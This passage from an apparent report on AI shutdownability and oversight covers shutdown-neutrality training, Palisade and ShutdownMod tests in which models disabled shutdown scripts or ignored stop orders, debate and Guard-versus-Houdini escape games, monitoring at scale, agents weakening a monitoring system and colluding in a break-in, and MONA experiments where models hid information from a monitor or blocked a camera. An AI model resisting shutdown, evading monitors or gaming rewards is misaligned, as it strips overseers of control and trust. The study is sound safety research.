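To train for neutrality, the researchers gave each model a series of similar choices and reduced its reward each time it repeated a run length. They trained four open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. The models learned to vary the length of their runs and almost always chose the better piece of work for the length they had picked. In tests like the one in the table, the share of answers that gave something up to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models with ordinary reward training. It was 17 to 27 points lower when influencing shutdown brought only a small benefit.

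An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported larger effects, including a fall from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model's average probability of influencing shutdown. In October 2026, the researchers announced that the order of the answer options had partly driven some of their results, and repeated the tests with bigger models and randomised orders. The corrected effect is real but modest, and it was measured in multiple-choice answers about imaginary jobs rather than in the behaviour of an agent with access to its own off switch.

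Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's main theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. Similarly, an urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to stop once asked. This is essentially the reasoning of the off-switch game, and it assumes that the agent cares enough about those wishes. Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if training has failed to produce such an agent.

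Thorstad also argues that neutrality reduces an agent's usefulness too much. He describes a simple game in which the agent has two moves but can press a button to get three more, which lets it collect extra coins. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Operators could avoid much of this loss by setting the length of each run themselves. But the parcel robot might need a few minutes to charge its battery. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral robot would not do this on its own initiative, so the hospital would have to arrange it.

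### The Palisade experiments

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether language models would let a computer shut them down. They gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems, and the models had to run a command to request each new problem. Partway through, the models learned that the next request would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, for example by disabling the script.

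Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when they told it to comply even if this interfered with its current task, and to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

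Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explained much of this. The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but were not clearly told which mattered more. Some also misinterpreted the shutdown procedure, which required them to request the next problem. When the researchers clarified both points, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace them. All three also complied when told to shut down after finishing the problems.

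These results count against a general drive to survive, which should have been most evident when the models faced replacement. But they fit the instrumental argument for self-preservation well, since it requires only that shutdown would interrupt a task. Which explanation is right matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If resistance comes from the task, a clear instruction can easily remove it, but somebody has to include that instruction every time and the model has to keep giving it priority over the task.

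Thorstad adds that the models caused no catastrophe by solving a few more problems, and that most of the 13 did not stubbornly resist shutdown. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do if staying on could cause a disaster. It does show that several capable models will work around a shutdown mechanism when their task appears to require it.

### Tests on 2026 models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested stop orders in more ordinary work. The researchers inserted a stop order into recordings of agents and developers at work, then asked a model to respond. Seven models faced six kinds of order at ten points in each of 150 recordings, a total of 63,000 tests. A model could check a digital signature to see whether an order came from its authorised operator.

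Overall, the models failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of orders in a set of software repairs, 3.6 per cent in Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks), and 1.4 per cent in real developers' sessions. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2. The last column covers tests in which the researchers hid a false stop order in a file or query result that the model read while working, so the correct response was to carry on.

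| Model | Ignored the order, signature check available | Ignored the order, no signature check | Obeyed a false order, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
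| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini's result shows why plain obedience is not enough. If a model stops whenever a text tells it to, its operators can shut it down easily, but so can anybody else. Fable 5 had the opposite problem. It ignored nearly a quarter of the orders when it could not verify them, but obeyed every order in this set when signatures were available.

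A signature check does not solve the whole problem. In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. Some models said they wanted to finish first. When ordered to stop because its budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the other two sets, most models that failed to comply continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who looked only for explicit refusals would have missed most of the failures.

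The rates slightly overstate resistance, because in the developers' sessions about 18 per cent of the failures researchers could classify came from models that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. The tests also measure only how a model responds to an order, not whether it would act beforehand to prevent the order from reaching it, which is more dangerous according to the theory.

In these experiments, a fairly small open model resisted most often and GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stopped, so resistance did not simply increase with capability. In Palisade's tests, by contrast, the most capable models resisted most. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, so a model that obeys stop orders can still do serious harm before anyone gives one.

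### Many copies, speed and dependence

Even a very low failure rate matters when people have to stop many agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the table is 0.3 per cent. If 1,200 agents, roughly the number on the message board in July, each had that probability of ignoring an order to stop, about four would continue on average, and the chance that all of them would stop would be less than 3 per cent. This assumes that the agents respond independently, but copies of one model may make the same choice, and agents that exchange messages may persuade each other to continue.

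Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that ordering an agent to stop does little if it can still use its tools. Operators can cut off that access in the software around the model, whether or not the model complies. They also have to find any access the agents have gained on their own. The article recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they are inactive and can no longer reach its systems. It says these drills should cover whole teams of agents, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

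People have little time to decide whether to stop a fast-acting agent. If the agent runs a command every ten seconds and its operators take 15 minutes to agree to stop it, it runs another 90 commands in the meantime. An automatic cut-off can act faster, but it will sometimes interrupt harmless work, which may tempt operators to disable it.

An immediate stop can also be dangerous. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is told to shut down while constructing a building. It might endanger people nearby if it stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, but taking down everything it has started building first might require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days. The agent would then have a legitimate reason to stay on, and people would have to judge whether it was using the time properly.

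People who depend on a system are less willing to switch it off. Suppose the hospital has replaced its porters with parcel robots, so that switching them off leaves the wards without medicines and is worth −8 instead of 0. In the off-switch game, even a human who never errs would then allow a plan worth −5. For the original plan, with a 0.6 probability of being good, the value of deferring to such a human falls from 6 to 2.8, and the robot defers only if the human errs less than about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent before. If the hospital keeps enough porters to cover a shift, switching the robots off does much less harm, and both figures move back towards their original values.

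## Whether human oversight keeps pace

Operators can stop an agent in time only if somebody notices it doing something wrong. Suppose a hospital uses software agents to rewrite the programs that steer its parcel robots. The staff may be unable to tell whether a new routing program is safe. They may understand each change but receive thousands a day. Or they may rely on the agent's explanation of a change, which may not give the real reason for it. These problems need different remedies. For example, hiring more reviewers helps with the number of changes but doesn't make a difficult program easier to judge.

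### Work that is too hard to judge

*Scalable oversight* means methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method, *debate*, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending it.

Suppose one system claims a total for 1,024 hospital invoices, and its opponent disagrees. The first system states a subtotal for each half of the pile. The opponent picks the half whose subtotal is wrong, and they divide that half in the same way. After ten rounds one invoice is left, and the judge can check it in seconds without adding up the pile.

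Debate works because the opponent can locate the error. But a debater could give a long argument with a flaw that the opponent can't find, even if the opponent knows the conclusion is false. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues on when debate still works despite such arguments.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent, and that of AI judges from 48 to 76 per cent. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that the benefit was much less consistent when the debaters had no extra information. Debate has therefore helped most clearly when judges lacked facts rather than when they couldn't follow the reasoning.

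In *recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people first train AI assistants on small jobs they can rate themselves, then use those assistants to help rate harder work. The ratings from that harder work train a stronger system, which can help rate still harder work. For the routing program, one assistant might summarise the changes while another looks for ways to make two robots collide. The method works only if rating can be split into parts that people can judge. Every assistant could miss a flaw that arises only when the parts interact, and an early assistant's mistakes can spread to all the systems it helps to train.

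People can also rate each step of a system's reasoning instead of only its final answer, which catches right answers reached for wrong reasons. For a 2023 study, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 ratings of individual steps in mathematical solutions. They trained one network to rate steps and another to rate final answers, then used each to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. The solution chosen was correct for 78 per cent of problems with the network that rated steps, and for 72 per cent with the other. But steps in mathematics are unusually easy to judge one by one. Judging a step such as "nobody needs the staff lift at ten" requires knowledge of the particular hospital ward, and a rater without it could miss an error.

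Also in 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a supervisor's ratings are worse than the system's own judgement. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level, well above its teacher's. This *weak-to-strong generalisation* was much weaker when the task was to predict which answers people prefer. A 2024 analysis by Hunter Lang and colleagues suggests that the student outdoes its teacher if it can't learn the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. A consistent bias is easier to learn than random mistakes, so if raters always prefer confident answers, a stronger model will probably learn to sound confident.

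### How oversight scales with capability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", who oversees, and a "Houdini", who tries to escape oversight. Every model gets one rating for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If G and H are the ratings of the two players,

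P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in 11. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is just able to play, rise with general ability, and level off once play is nearly perfect. Ratings in a simple counting game followed this pattern.

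| Game | What happens | Role that gains more from general ability | Oversight success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A Guard inspects a program for a hidden flaw | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | Guard | 9.4% |

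The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. All four figures are extrapolations to a gap of 400 points, because the weakest and strongest of the 14 models were only 274 points apart.

The detailed results of Backdoor Code are more encouraging than its success rate. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but Guards found the working backdoors of stronger models as easily as those of weaker ones. However, Engels and colleagues warn that these backdoors were often obvious to humans, whereas a real attack could be spread over several files. The models were also playing an assigned role, and a system that had learned to deceive during training might be better at it.

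### What repeated oversight adds

A weak overseer might do better by supervising a slightly stronger system, which then supervises an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. The percentages above are already based on the best number of steps for each game.

To see what the steps add, suppose the final system is 800 general points above the first overseer, and each general point adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The table gives the chance that every step succeeds, calculated with the paper's formula.

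| Number of steps | If the Guard is 400 points ahead at equal general ability | If neither role has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

With four steps, a Guard who starts with the advantage wins each game 76 per cent of the time, so the chance of winning all four is about 33 per cent. More steps make each game easier but add another chance to fail. If the game favours neither side, extra steps only lower the chance of success, so repeated oversight can help only when overseers already have an advantage.

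The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but a deceptive model that passes its check becomes the next overseer and could let its successors through. Even small risks add up over time. If a new generation of systems arrives every four months and each has a 10 per cent chance of permanently escaping oversight, the chance that people are still in control falls to one half after about 26 months.

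### More work than people can read

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The agents made more than a billion decisions that month. If 100 people read these decisions for eight hours a day, spending ten seconds on each, they would get through about 6 million, or 0.6 per cent, in the month's 21 working days. Reading them all would take more than 16,500 people, and ten seconds is rarely enough to judge a change to a program.

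Reading a random 0.6 per cent of decisions can still reveal repeated behaviour. If agents did something harmful once in every million decisions, the 100 readers would have a 99.8 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. But they would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing a harmful act that happened once.

Anthropic therefore uses AI systems to decide what people should see. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that a monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000. That is roughly 21,000 in August. The 100 readers could spend ten minutes on each using about a fifth of their working time. A separate system examines records afterwards. According to Mint, this system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious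 cases reach a human.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that this second system flags one or two in every 1,000 records. If both figures count the same kind of record, the system examines 50 to 100 million records a week, and people see at most about one in a million. Human oversight at this scale is mainly checking whether the filters work.

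Figures for a different Anthropic filter, which looks for harmful user requests, show how hard that can be. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the filter finds 78 per cent of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier finds, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If 100 conversations in a million were high-priority cases, the filter would find 94 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. These percentages also don't show how many harmful conversations both systems miss.

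OpenAI's monitoring for outside developers runs in parallel with the agent, and the company's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern. Stopping the agent then doesn't undo the action. Screening each action before the agent takes it avoids this problem but makes the agent wait.

Companies also have a reason to review less. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review takes a fifth of a project's time and AI systems make everything else instantaneous, the project goes only five times as fast, and any further gain has to come from faster or less thorough review. Capability benchmarks would not reveal such a change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that researchers separately track whether oversight keeps up as AI systems take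 over more of AI research.

### Evidence about the agent's reasons

An overseer who can't judge a result may still understand the reasoning behind it well enough to judge that. Someone who couldn't find a flaw in 2,000 lines of routing software will understand a note in the agent's written reasoning saying that it made the safety test pass by skipping it. A monitoring program can search for such notes much faster than people can. Investigators worked out what the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were trying to do from their written reasoning.

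A model's written reasoning is informative because current language models often need it. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each token, so it has to work through a long problem in writing. It can do an easy task without writing out its reasoning, which leaves an overseer with no reasoning to read. A model can also reach an answer for one reason and write down another.

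A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and cited by Gizmodo, called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. One danger is that a model penalised whenever its reasoning mentions cheating may keep cheating and only learn to stop mentioning it. For this reason, OpenAI tries not to grade written reasoning during reinforcement learning, although it has sometimes done so by accident. Rewarding good reasoning steps can improve the work but also make the steps less reliable as evidence.

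Changes to the network could have a similar effect. In a *looped Transformer*, information passes through the same layers several times before the model produces the next token, so more of the reasoning can happen in internal numbers that people can't read. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of this design in GPT-6 Astra alarmed several safety experts. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

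More capable models might also learn to control what they write. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggle to do this, which was reassuring. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, although the company considers Astra better aligned.

A clean record of an agent's reasoning is more reassuring if a misbehaving agent would probably have revealed itself there, but an overseer cannot tell how probable that was from the clean record alone. Suppose that one agent in 100 is misbehaving. A clean record lowers the probability of misbehaviour from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent if a misbehaving agent's reasoning would reveal it 90 per cent of the time, but only to 0.7 per cent if it would do so 30 per cent of the time.

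Evidence can also disappear because an agent interferes with monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system during coding tasks, and that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). This risk depends partly on what an agent can change. An agent that can edit its own monitoring software may weaken it through a misunderstanding alone, so developers have good reason to prevent agents from modifying it.

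### When checking can keep up

The best argument that oversight can keep pace is that overseers can use AI too, and that checking work is often easier than doing it. Finding a rota that gives 200 nurses the rest the law requires may take a long search, but a simple program can check the finished rota almost instantly. The same is true of a mathematical proof written in a language that a computer can verify. In these cases, more compute makes the work better without making it harder to check.

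It is much harder to check that something harmful is absent than that it is present. One failed test proves that a program has a flaw, but a program can pass a thousand tests and still have one, especially if whoever wrote it chose where to hide the flaw. Checking also gives little protection when a decision's consequences take years to appear. If an agent recommends closing a hospital ward, nobody can run the hospital both with and without the ward to see which works better.

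AI overseers improve with compute. In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied, general ability helped the overseer (the "Guard") more than the model it oversaw (the "Houdini"). Suppose an overseer in such a game is 100 rating points behind, so it wins 36 per cent of the time. If both models then gain 200 points of general ability, which raises the overseer's rating by 200 and the other model's by 100, the overseer wins half the time. If only the overseen model improves, the overseer's chance of winning falls to 24 per cent. The advantage therefore helps only if developers keep upgrading their overseers and can trust the new ones.

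A copy of the agent would be as capable as the agent it oversees, but it may have the same blind spots or cooperate with the agent. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions together miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but still miss 10 per cent if they are copies that make the same mistakes. Using several different models, including older ones, reduces this problem. An overseer that only makes predictions might also have less reason to cooperate with the agent.

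This checking competes with other work for compute. Anthropic spent about 6 per cent of its AI research compute on safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni, and about 12 per cent of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. The company calls these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. They cover all safety research, not just oversight, so they don't show whether the company's monitors are improving as fast as its agents.

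## Designs that limit goal pursuit or separate it from prediction

Overseers would have less to catch if developers built systems that had no goals of their own or pursued goals only within limits. Researchers have proposed several such designs. Each makes the system somewhat less useful, and extra compute affects each design differently.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues call their non-agentic system *Scientist AI*. It answers questions with probabilities and has two parts. The world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and weights them. The *inference machine*, a neural network, takes a question and estimates the probability of an answer, averaged over the theories. A theory's weight is proportional to

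2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

The first factor favours short theories, as in AIXI, and the second favours theories that fit the data. Unlike AIXI, the system receives no reward and chooses no actions.

Suppose the parcel robot asks to use the staff lift at ten o'clock, and two theories fit the hospital's lift records equally well. Under the first, emergency teams need the lift at random times, and the robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of delaying one. Under the second, a team comes at about ten every morning, and the robot has a 10 per cent chance of delaying it. The second theory takes two more bits to state, so it gets a quarter of the first one's weight. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the average risk is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 10, or about 2.1 per cent. A system that kept only the more probable theory would report 0.1 per cent.

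The hospital could use this estimate as a guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 1 per cent. This guardrail is a separate system that can veto actions, unlike LeCun's guardrail costs, which are terms in the planner's sum. It also averages over possible meanings of the safety rule, so it can block an action that is harmful under only some plausible readings of "harm". *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Depending on the predicted consequences, the system allows the patch, holds it for more checks or a person's approval, or uses a safer fallback instead.

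Unlike a language model, Scientist AI also separates what a text claims from the fact that someone wrote it. If a ward manager writes that the lift is free at ten, the training data record only that she wrote it. The system treats whether the lift is free as a hidden cause and has to estimate its probability. Bengio and colleagues hope that a system trained this way will report what is probably true instead of what people would say, and that it won't pick up human drives by imitating human writing.

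### Why compute might make it safer

Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI becomes safer with more compute because its training objective has only one best solution, the probabilities that follow from the data and the weights on theories. Better training brings the network's answers closer to those probabilities, leaving less room for answers that serve a hidden purpose. Data do not limit this process in the usual way, because the world model can generate as many practice examples as available compute allows. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network.

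One condition of the claim is that the question's premise, X, must be possible. The probability of Y given X is P(X and Y)/P(X), which is 0/0 if X contradicts what the system knows. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, so Bengio and colleagues would reject questions with impossible or extremely improbable premises.

Training also has to find the good theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to searching for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. If training never finds the theory about the ten o'clock team, the system will confidently report a risk of 0.1 per cent. More compute makes such an omission less likely but can't rule it out. The guarantee holds only as compute grows without limit, so a real system would need margins of error and stricter thresholds.

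Even the unique correct answer is correct only given the data, so a predictor with unlimited compute may still estimate a low risk for a lift if nobody has recorded the fault in its brakes. When Bengio and colleagues made their proposal in 2025, researchers had tried the training methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A predictor can influence the world without taking any action, because people act on its forecasts. For example, if a Scientist AI forecasts a more than 50 per cent chance that a hospital ward will run out of a drug, the nurses might hoard it.

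| Published probability of a shortage | What the nurses do | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing unusual | 10% |
| 90% | Hoard the drug | 90% |

Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a purely predictive system might in effect be free to choose between such self-fulfilling prophecies. In 2025 they proposed asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which gives 10 per cent in the example.

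The remedy works less well when publishing a forecast makes it wrong. If the pharmacy orders extra stock whenever the forecast exceeds 50 per cent, and the order cuts the probability of a shortage from 90 to 10 per cent, then either figure becomes inaccurate once published. The forecast that assumes nobody will read it, 90 per cent, is a useful warning but a poor prediction of what will happen.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that estimates what would follow from publishing each possible forecast. A separate program then chooses which forecast to publish, using rules that people can read and audit. For example, it might choose the accurate forecast with the lowest predicted harm. This choice still steers the outcome, but through a written rule instead of a network's hidden preference.

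### How a predictor becomes an agent

Bengio and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. For example, a short program could ask which action would most probably lead to 40 deliveries today, send the answer to a parcel robot, add the result to the next question, and repeat. Scientist AI's lack of memory between questions doesn't prevent this, because the program supplies the memory.

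For such a user, extra compute makes the predictions more accurate and the resulting agent more capable. The proposed defence is a second copy of Scientist AI that estimates whether each answer could cause harm. Its threshold has to allow for repetition, because if each action carries an independent 0.1 per cent risk of harm, the chance of at least one harmful result in 1,000 actions is 63 per cent. The 2026 paper also notes that many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk, and leaves the rules for dividing a total risk budget to future work.

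A guard also has to understand what it is guarding against, so Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as capable as the system it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI filtering prompts for a more powerful agent could not reliably block every harmful one. It adds that if the guard is just as capable as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. Bengio and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that the agent itself might be a Scientist AI with a loop around it and its guardrails in place. They expect stronger guarantees to require restrictions on how people build the agent.

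### What LawZero has shown so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Its main theoretical result is the 2026 paper's bound on how probable it is that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. We group all possible predictors by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

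Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider, such as an escape from human oversight, would require many false reassurances that fit together. They expect C to be small because of what they call *consequence-invariant* training, which does not reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Such training might still favour dangerous predictors by accident, but it would not directly select for them.

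They give an example of what the formal version of this condition excludes. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and its direction depends partly on the published forecast. A forecaster could steer the number to 5 by publishing forecasts that make "up" more probable below 5 and "down" more probable above it. A consequence-invariant forecaster cannot do this, because if it pushes the number up from some value, it must push it down equally from the negative of that value. It could still steer the number to 0, because that takes a downward push above 0 and an equal upward push below it.

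The bound follows from a few lines of algebra, so the result depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Nobody can calculate R or C yet. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. Sampling networks at random helps little, because a network with random parameters almost never predicts well. The bound also does not cover errors caused by too little data or compute, deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built on the predictor, or groups of predictors that interact. The paper specifies what the program that labels claims and facts must do, but doesn't supply the program.

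LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and asked it which one. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they also learned to distinguish added random noise from *dropout*, a technique developers have used in training that switches off parts of a model's activity. A model that can detect signs of training might behave differently during training. The results are therefore a reason to be careful about trusting good behaviour during training, but they don't show whether Scientist AI works.

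In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components of Scientist AI at scale. The claim that more compute makes the system safer still rests mainly on theory.

### Quantilisers

A developer who needs an agent can instead limit how hard it pursues its goal. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the *quantiliser* in 2016. It starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what human porters do in a given situation, and ranks them by how well they serve the goal. It then chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common each action is, whereas a maximiser would always take the top action.

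Because the quantiliser discards all but a fraction q of ordinary behaviour, no action can become more than 1/q times as probable as before:

P(harm from the quantiliser) ≤ P(harm from ordinary behaviour) / q

Suppose that one ordinary action in a million would cause a disaster, and that q is 1 per cent. In the worst case, every disastrous action is in the top 1 per cent because the goal is badly misspecified. The probability of disaster is then 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are disastrous or why the goal favours them.

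The next table adds the benefit, assuming that the value of ordinary actions follows a normal distribution and that the agent ranks them correctly.

| Fraction chosen from (q) | Average value, in standard deviations above ordinary | Highest possible risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
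| Top 0.0001% | 4.9 | no limit |

Each step from the second row to the fourth multiplies the possible risk by ten and adds less value than the step before. A quantiliser is therefore a reasonable way to do somewhat better than people at things they already do, but a poor way to get something they would almost never think of, because a q small enough to select a one-in-a-million idea gives no protection against equally rare disasters.

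The bound holds however good or bad the ranking of actions is, so using more compute to rank them doesn't weaken it. Using more compute to learn what people ordinarily do can make the bound more reliable. If the agent's model of that behaviour makes disasters 100 times too common, the worst-case chance of disaster at a q of 1 per cent rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

The bound applies to each choice separately. If the quantilising parcel robot makes 1,000 choices a day, it could cause a disaster every 10 days, whereas human porters in its place would cause one about every 1,000 days. A disaster that takes two particular choices could become up to 10,000 times as probable, because the factor of 100 applies to each choice. Quantilising over whole days of work would keep the factor at 100 even for these disasters, but the agent would need a good model of entire working days. Ordinary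 behaviour must also remain safe when machines copy it. For example, 50 robots that take the staff lift at the same moment might block it for an hour, even though one porter who takes it causes little trouble.

### Short horizons with human approval

In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action that leads to high rewards later, even if nobody understands how. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus a score from an overseer, who judges before seeing the outcome whether the action seems a good step towards the long-term aim.

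If the parcel robot takes over the staff lift, it makes 5 fewer deliveries in the first hour and benefits only later. Under MONA, later deliveries don't count toward the reward for what the robot does in the first hour. The robot therefore learns to take over the lift only if its overseer rates that step more than 5 points higher than leaving the lift alone. It can still learn to spend an hour charging its battery, because an overseer who understands batteries will give that step a high score.

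Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where ordinary training leads to reward hacking over several steps:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a solution, and it earned a reward if the solution passed its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the overseer's score for the tests removed this incentive, and the solutions were more often correct.
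- A language model wrote a summary of a loan application and then used the summary to make a decision. The reward favoured decisions biased by nationality, and a monitor looked for references to nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to pass the information to itself in a disguised form, but MONA did not.
- In a small grid world, an agent earned rewards for pushing boxes into a hole, and a camera was meant to end the run after one box. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes. The agent trained with MONA delivered one box.

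These results are good evidence that MONA can remove a particular incentive. However, the tasks were short, and the researchers knew which exploit to look for. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, so a robot that could alter its parcel counter in one step would still have an incentive to do so.

With MONA, more training compute makes the agent better at earning immediate reward and approval, but training does not reward it for setting up a later exploit. However, an agent with more inference compute can do a great deal of planning within one step, and approval is useful only while the overseer can judge what the agent proposes. The agent also won't learn strategies that work for reasons no overseer recognises. A chess player trained this way, for example, would not learn a brilliant sacrifice that its teacher considered a blunder.

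### Separate services and readable plans

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services instead of one agent that pursues broad goals. Each service would do a bounded task with limited resources and then stop. A hospital might use one service to forecast demand for the lifts, another to propose delivery routes and a third to check those routes for dangers. Other services could help develop new ones, so progress wouldn't depend on one system that improves itself.

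More compute would make each service better at its task, but the safety of the whole system depends on how people connect the services. If a program sends every proposed route to the robots without any checks, the services together form an agent, even though no single service is one. Systems given separate tasks may also cooperate. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone on individual tasks before the Hugging Face break-in, but they found a shared channel and cooperated. Drexler's services would need enforced limits on communication, which would slow down some useful work.

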